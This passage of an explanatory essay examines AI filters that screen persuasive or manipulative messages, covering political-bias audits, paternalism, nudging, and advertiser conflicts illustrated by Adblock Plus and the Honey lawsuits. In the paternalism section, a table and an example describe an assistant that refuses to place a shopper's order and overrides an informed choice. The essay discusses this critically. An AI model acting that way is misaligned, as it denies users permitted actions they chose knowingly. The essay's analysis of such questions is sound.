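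Google has since changed its rules for campaigns. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026) describes a programme that opened on 8 September, two months before the midterm elections. Candidates, parties and political action committees can join if they register their domain and users mark fewer than 0.3% of their emails as spam. Some Republicans welcomed this as a chance to fix the problem, while some Democrats feared it would help committees that raise money but spend little of it on campaigns. CaptainDNS's *Gmail verifies the sender, not the desire to receive those emails* points out that joining doesn't guarantee a place in the inbox, and that a campaign that stays over the spam limit for 14 days risks suspension.

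A published limit is easier to check than a secret score, and it applies to both parties. It could still have unequal effects, since opponents could sign up for a campaign's emails just to report them. A persuasion filter that pools its users' reports would have the same weakness.

### Bias in the model itself

A filter that runs on a language model could also pick up political bias from the model's training text. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, gave copies of a model extra training on either left-leaning or right-leaning text, then used the same examples to train all the copies to detect misinformation. The left-leaning copies were stricter with misinformation from right-leaning outlets and more lenient with misinformation from left-leaning ones, and the right-leaning copies did the reverse. These were small, older models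 with deliberately slanted training, so the effect in a current filter could be much weaker.

A model's judgment of a text can also change when the model is told who wrote it. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements. The models mostly agreed with one another when no author was named. When the researchers attributed the same statements to a person from China, the ratings fell, including those from the Chinese model DeepSeek.

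Neither experiment tested whether a model labels an argument for one party manipulative but accepts an equivalent argument for the other. But the second experiment suggests that, as a precaution, a filter could judge a message's wording before it receives the sender's name, and check the sender's identity separately. The name then could not affect the verdict on the argument, though the argument itself will often reveal the party.

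### How to audit a filter for bias

Comparing the share of each party's messages that a filter flags is a poor test of whether it treats them equally. Suppose 20% of one party's emails and 10% of the other's are manipulative. For both parties, the filter catches 80% of manipulative emails (its recall) and wrongly flags 5% of the rest (its false-alarm rate). It will flag 20% of the first party's emails and 12.5% of the second's. Forcing these two figures to match would mean missing more of the first party's manipulative emails or wrongly flagging more of the second party's honest ones. An auditor should instead compare the filter's recall and false-alarm rate for each party.

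Even then, the filter's alarms will be more accurate for one party than for the other. In this example, 80% of its alarms about the first party are correct, but only 64% of those about the second. Each party could therefore use a true statistic to argue that the filter is unfair to it, the first by counting its flags and the second by counting its wrong flags. The filter's makers should decide in advance which measure they will hold it to, and publish that measure.

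The cleanest way to audit a filter for uneven treatment is with mirrored messages. The auditor writes one version of an appeal such as "Give by midnight or they will raise your taxes" for each party, changing only the names and the donation link. Any consistent difference in the filter's verdicts then comes from those changes. Swapping the names and the link separately can show which change matters, and would have made Targeted Victory's test more informative.

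Many arguments have no counterpart from the other party, because the parties campaign on different subjects. For these, an auditor could match real messages on length, tone and topic, as Iqbal and colleagues did, and also on the sender's complaint rate and spam-trap record. People from both parties would need to label the messages without seeing how the filter classified them. Messages that the two parties' labelers disagree on should form a separate group, because there is no agreed label to check the filter against.

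An auditor would also need about 1,060 harmless messages from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-alarm rates of 5% and 8%. Detecting smaller differences would take many more. Updating the underlying model could change the result, so the filter's makers would have to repeat the test after each update.

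## Paternalism and control over the filter

Even a filter that treats every sender fairly affects what its user gets to read, and it does so for the user's own good. Philosophers call such interference paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* proposes that one person acts paternalistically towards another when three conditions hold:

1. The action interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
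2. The other person has not consented to it.
3. The only reason for it is the belief that it will make that person better off.

A filter that someone chooses to install seems not to be paternalistic, because paternalism requires acting without the person's consent. But this holds only if installing the filter counts as consent to everything it later does.

### Uninformed and informed choices

The philosopher Joel Feinberg defended what he called soft paternalism, which permits interference only when a person isn't choosing knowingly and freely. The encyclopedia illustrates it with John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. Nobody can warn him because he speaks another language. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and let him cross if he knows and still wants to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop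 him even then.

Feinberg, writing about criminal law, accepted harm to oneself as a reason for a ban only when the conduct is "less than substantially voluntary" (Arneson 2005, *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*). The same test works for software. The table applies it to the store that falsely claims its washing machine will cost more after midnight.

| Action | What the filter does | If the shopper believes the deadline | If the shopper knows it is false |
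|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Shows that the price has not changed in five weeks | Supplies the missing fact | Costs a moment's reading |
| Warn | Adds that the deadline may be a sales tactic | Supplies the fact and advises caution | Becomes nagging if repeated |
| Hide | Removes the deadline from the chat | Prevents the mistake without explaining it | Withholds a clue to how the store sells |
| Decide | Refuses to place the order that night | Prevents a rushed purchase | Overrides an informed choice |

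Informing or warning people hardly counts as paternalism. According to the encyclopedia, a health warning on a cigarette packet does not interfere with smokers' liberty. A filter's note beside a chat is similar.

Hiding a message is harder to defend, even on Feinberg's view. The man at the bridge is told about the damage and then decides for himself, whereas a filter that silently removes a message does so without any check on what its user knew. A filter could follow the bridge example more closely by covering the message with a note ("This deadline appears to be false") and showing the original on request. The delay should be short, since making people type an answer before continuing did not protect them better in the AI Watchdog trial.

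An assistant that decides for the user can also override their values. The encyclopedia distinguishes weak paternalism, which corrects only a person's means to their own ends, from strong paternalism, which also corrects the ends. Suppose an assistant refuses to buy the £640 machine because an equally quiet one costs £430. The refusal corrects the means if the shopper cares only about noise and price, but it overrules their taste if they also like the look of the expensive machine.

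### Why a filter can support autonomy

The simplest defence of a filter is that its user chose it. People often arrange their surroundings to influence their own later behaviour, for example by keeping biscuits out of sight. Reijula and Hertwig (2022) call this self-nudging. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that predictably affects what people choose, without removing any option or making it much more expensive. A shopper who installs a live monitor to avoid rushed purchases is nudging themselves. But this defence doesn't cover a filter that comes switched on with a new phone, because the phone's maker chose it.

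Manipulation also interferes with choice, so removing it can restore the user's control. According to El-Sayed and colleagues, manipulation can bypass a person's reasoning by working outside their awareness, or it can stir up emotions that the person notices but that go against their considered judgment. The argument for a filter is strongest when manipulation bypasses reasoning. It is weaker for emotional appeals, because someone who sees a charity's picture of a starving child may know why it is there and give gladly. That gift is voluntary by Feinberg's test, so a filter has no good reason to hide the appeal.

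The remaining argument is that nobody can check everything. In Hackenburg and colleagues' policy experiments, the AI made a checkable claim roughly every 23 seconds. People already rely on doctors and consumer magazines to judge things they can't check themselves, and few would say that this makes them less free. But they can question a doctor or get a second opinion, so relying on a filter is comparable only if users can inspect its work and replace it.

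### Consent to messages the user never sees

Someone who agreed in March to let a filter hide manipulative messages doesn't know about the particular email it hides in June. The encyclopedia's second condition for paternalism requires only that consent is missing, and a person who is unaware of an action may have neither accepted nor refused it. Agreeing once to use the filter may therefore not be enough to keep its later decisions from being paternalistic.

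Spam filters also hide messages with only the user's general consent, and few people object. However, people largely agree on what spam is, while trained annotators often disagree about what counts as manipulation. General consent is a more convincing justification when users would agree with most of the individual decisions.

The encyclopedia describes a test under which a nudge limits autonomy if the person would reject its influence on learning of it, and the nudge would then stop working. A filter could apply this test by showing its user a random sample of hidden messages each month and asking whether it should have hidden them. If the user would object to 5% of hidden messages, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one of those, and three monthly samples together have a 95% chance. The review would take a few minutes a month and make the user's consent to the filtering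 somewhat better informed.

### When the filter itself persuades

Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor was a second layer of persuasion. Critics have long objected to nudges on similar grounds, because nudges can work on people who don't notice them.

Nudges vary in transparency, depending on whether people can see them, know their purpose and know how they work. Students in a cafeteria can see that the salad is at eye level without realising that someone put it there to make them eat more of it. The barking dog in AI Watchdog was more transparent, since participants could see it and were told which tactic was suspected. A filter that reorders an inbox without telling the user is less transparent than the salad placement.

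Telling users how a filter influences them need not make it less effective. The encyclopedia cites a study of end-of-life care in which a preselected option kept its influence even after people learned that it had been preselected because defaults usually sway choices. This is only one study in a very different setting, but it gives filter makers little excuse for secrecy.

A visible warning can still be unfair. A note such as "Don't let this store trick you" pressures the shopper much as a false deadline does. The filter's notes should meet the same standard it applies to others: they should be true, show their evidence and avoid scare tactics. The filter's makers could run the notes through their own classifier before release.

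User ratings alone can't show whether the warnings are fair. The encyclopedia describes experiments by Fox and Tannenbaum in which people on the left supported nudges when they were illustrated with liberal aims and opposed the same nudges when they were illustrated with conservative ones. People on the right did the reverse. Users may similarly approve of a filter that is strict with their opponents.

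### Whether users lose the skill

If a filter catches every false deadline, its user gets little practice at spotting them. The encyclopedia raises a similar objection to defaults. People who benefit from sticking with a good default don't learn to question defaults, and the good result may even reinforce their habit of accepting them.

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) proposed boosting as an alternative to nudging. A boost builds a skill that people can use by themselves, ideally long after the training ends. For example, a filter could explain why the deadline in a sales message is suspicious and show the user how to look up past prices, instead of just removing the message.

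The evidence for such training is mixed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people in which practice with weakened forms of manipulation helped people judge information without making them distrust everything. They also cite five studies with 7,286 people in which training helped people recognise emotional manipulation, but improved their judgment of what was true only when it came with a reminder to think about accuracy. Most of this research used fixed texts, not conversations.

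No published trial seems to have tested whether long use of a persuasion filter weakens people's own judgment. Researchers could give a filter to half of a group for three months, remove it, and then have everyone talk to the same persuader. If the former users gave in more often than the others, the filter would have made them dependent on it.

Even then, a filter could be worth having, just as many people use calculators even though their mental arithmetic suffers. Some users also need protection more than training. Gwern's great-aunt, for example, would probably have gained little from a course on manipulation.

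### Unwelcome arguments that are true

Users can also use a filter to block arguments they dislike. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory could tell it to hide every message that disputes the theory, and would lose the chance to have a false belief corrected. This is another reason for a filter's default settings to screen messages based only on their methods of argument.

If an informed adult still wants the filter to hide messages that oppose their views, a soft paternalist has to respect that choice, as they would a decision to read only one newspaper. Democracy may suffer when voters hear only one side, but that objection concerns harm to other people rather than the user's own good. The filter can at least make the choice visible by reporting, for example, that it hid 12 messages this week because they opposed the user's view on housing.

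Mill thought that anyone who wants to interfere with an adult must justify it, but that with a child the burden falls on those who object. This supports letting parents screen a child's messages for scams and pressure. It gives much weaker support for screening out every opinion the parents don't share, which was one of Barnes's worries about these tools.

### An ad blocker that advertisers pay

Adblock Plus, a popular ad blocker, came to earn money from the companies it was supposed to restrain. An AI filter could do the same, but every defence of a filter so far assumes that it serves its user.

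Since 2011 Adblock Plus has let some adverts through under a programme called Acceptable Ads. These adverts must be clearly labelled, stay out of the main text and keep within size limits. On a desktop computer, for instance, they may fill no more than 15% of the part of a page visible when it first loads. Adblock Plus switches the programme on by default, on the grounds that advertisers will have more reason to make better adverts if most users leave it on. This default is a nudge for the benefit of websites as well as users, who can turn the programme off with a checkbox in the settings.

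Williams (2016), writing for the company in *Acceptable Ads explained*, said it charges only large participants, those that gain more than 10 million extra advert views a month, which make up about 10% of the total. The fee is a share of the extra revenue. Williams insisted that every advert must meet the criteria whether or not anyone pays, but would not disclose individual contracts. Fortune (2016) reported that Google and Amazon paid a large, unspecified amount. The fees also support the development of AdBlock, another blocker from the same company, according to AdBlock's *Acceptable Ads FAQ*.

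There is a reasonable case for the programme. It gives free websites some income and rewards less irritating adverts, and in 2017 the company handed control of the criteria to a committee that includes users. Adblock Plus also says that 83% of its users don't mind these adverts. However, the company earns more when its users see more adverts. The criteria also mostly concern appearance, so a small, well-placed and clearly labelled advert can still make false claims.

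Roongta, Jose and colleagues (2025), in *Sheep's clothing, wolfish impact*, compared the adverts shown with and without Adblock Plus in the US and Germany, using browsers set up to look like those of adults and minors. They counted an advert as problematic if it was deceptive, irritating or unsuitable for its audience, and found 13.6% more such adverts with Adblock Plus than with no blocker. For minors the increase was 21.8%. A language model classified the adverts, and its agreement with human experts was good (0.79, where 1 is perfect).

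The increase seems to come from the advertising exchanges that the programme lets through. The researchers suggest that format rules may deter better advertisers and leave worse ones, though they did not establish this. The study does not show that payment led to leniency, but it does show that a tool can follow its published rules and still serve its users badly because the rules measure the wrong thing.

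A persuasion filter could easily end up with a similar programme. A store might pay to have its bot certified as "acceptable persuasion", on condition that the bot identifies itself, sends short messages and mentions each product no more than twice. The bot could meet these conditions and still leave out a product's poor repair record.

### A shopping tool with other income

Honey, a free browser extension that looks for discount codes at checkout, is a more serious case. PayPal bought it in 2020 for $4 billion. The extension earns commissions from stores.

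A store typically pays commission to whoever last referred the buyer. It identifies the referrer from a cookie, a small file that a referral link leaves on the shopper's computer. If a shopper follows a YouTuber's link and a browser extension replaces the cookie at checkout, the extension's owner collects the YouTuber's commission. The networks that handle these payments therefore require extensions to "stand down", which means leaving an existing cookie alone.

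The creators' *Second Amended Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleges that Honey obeyed the rule when a user looked like a tester and ignored it when they looked like an ordinary shopper, according to PPC Land's *Honey loses 7,000 merchants as judge lets creator lawsuit proceed* (2026). Honey allegedly told them apart by account age, cashback points, the site they were on and whether their browser had visited a commission network's website.

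PayPal replied that the code predated its purchase of Honey and affected less than 0.1% of traffic, and that it had switched the code off. MegaLag, the YouTube journalist who investigated Honey, disputes this. He reports that Honey rebuilt the system in 2021 and that in 2023 it ignored the rule for nearly everyone whose browser showed no sign of visits to a network.

If the allegations are true, creators lost more than shoppers did. But MegaLag has also accused Honey of letting partner stores control which discount codes it showed, while telling shoppers that it found the best ones. That is closer to the risk with a persuasion filter, which could block less persuasion from stores that pay its provider.

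Honey's users have had less success in court than the creators. A federal judge in California dismissed a suit by British users on 15 June 2026 and barred them from filing it again. The judge found that Honey's commission agreements were lawful, according to Mealey's *Judge Dismisses U.K. Citizens’ Class Suit Over Deceptive Online Discount Finder* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Honey Browser Extension Defeats Consumer Discount Deception Suit* (2026) adds that the users could not connect the money they sought to any loss.

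The Honey users' privacy claim failed too. MediaPost's *Honey Browser Extension Defeats Privacy Claim* (2026) quotes the judge: "The very purpose of the extension plaintiffs downloaded was to track their browsing." A filter's maker could make the same argument, since a filter has to read its user's messages. MediaPost's *PayPal's Honey Users Want Appeals Court To Revive Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the users appealed in July.

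A week after that dismissal, the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the creators' suit continue (*Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint*, 2026). The court has not decided whether the allegations are true. The Performance Marketing Association, a trade group, expects a trial in late 2027.

### Assistants whose makers sell advertising

OpenAI, Google and Meta all offer assistants that could work as filters, and all three sell advertising. An assistant from one of these companies would have to evaluate sales pitches from the company's advertisers.

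Such a filter could still be useful despite this conflict of interest. Google has good reason to catch scams, because they drive people away from its products, but less reason to warn about a large advertiser that exaggerates within the law. Any favouritism would probably take the form of missing warnings, which users can't notice.

Outsiders could test whether a filter favors advertisers by sending it the same pitches under the names of advertisers and non-advertisers. If the filter gave warnings for 80% of the pitches under non-advertisers' names and 70% of those under advertisers' names, a tester would need about 290 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. A test of that size is feasible for a consumer group but not for a single user.

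### Records of who gives in

A filter also records which warnings its user ignores and which pitches work. Poonsiriwong and colleagues warn that a company with such records could identify the people easiest to steer. In their trial, participants who reported more trust in AI accepted more of the chatbot's steered suggestions (correlation 0.22) and were less aware of manipulation (−0.33).

Those correlations are too weak to pick out individuals, since a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in acceptance. Personality scores and survey answers also gave the persuader no clear advantage in the *LLM Wardens* trial. But a year of someone's real decisions should reveal much more than a questionnaire, such as that they buy whenever a bot mentions their children. The filter should delete such details once it no longer needs them, and its maker should never be able to sell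 them or use them to target adverts.

### What would keep a filter loyal

A log of everything the filter hid or changed, with a button to restore each item, would let users catch and reverse many mistakes. It would not show warnings the filter failed to give, and many people would never open it. Acceptable Ads has a public list of approved adverts and an off switch, but users who never look at the settings still get them.

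Users could also set their own rules, such as "never hide anything from my clinic" or "warn me about prices but not about politics", so that the filter's maker would make fewer value judgments for them. A model would still have to interpret the rules, and people tend to keep the default settings. For the most important choices, setup should present the options with none preselected.

Running an open-weight model on the user's own device keeps conversations away from the filter's maker, and anyone can test a copy of the model. But nobody can inspect a model's weights and tell how it will treat advertisers. Local software can also be controlled remotely. The Honey extension refreshed its stand-down rules from remote servers every hour, so its behaviour could change without a software update. A filter's maker should therefore publish its rules and blocklists along with the model, and keep old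 versions available so that others can see what changed.

Independent audits can find favouritism that no single user would notice, but they can fail if a program recognises auditors and behaves well only for them, as Honey allegedly did. Auditors therefore need accounts with ordinary histories, and access to the server's rules and decision logs as well as the code. They also need to be free of the same conflict of interest. The networks that policed Honey earned money from its sales, and the creators allege that one of them, Rakuten, knew of violations from 2020. Rakuten expelled Honey in January 2026 and had readmitted it by May.

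If a filter's maker charged users directly, it wouldn't need money from advertisers, though it could still take it. Subscriptions would leave out people who can't afford them, unless a public body or charity paid.

The law could impose a duty of loyalty. Balkin argued in 2016 that companies holding sensitive data should owe their users duties like those of doctors and lawyers. Such a duty might help people like the British Honey users, whose case failed partly because the commission agreements were lawful. Khan and Pozen objected in 2019 that a company that makes its money from advertising can't easily be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. This objection is strong when the duty would cover an entire advertising company, but weaker when it would cover a separate filter business that takes no money from the senders it screens.

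A broad duty to act in users' best interests would also bring back the problem of paternalism, because the maker would have to decide what those interests are. A narrower duty would be easier to enforce. It could ban payments from senders and any use of the records for selling, and require the filter to follow its user's instructions even when its maker thinks they are unwise.
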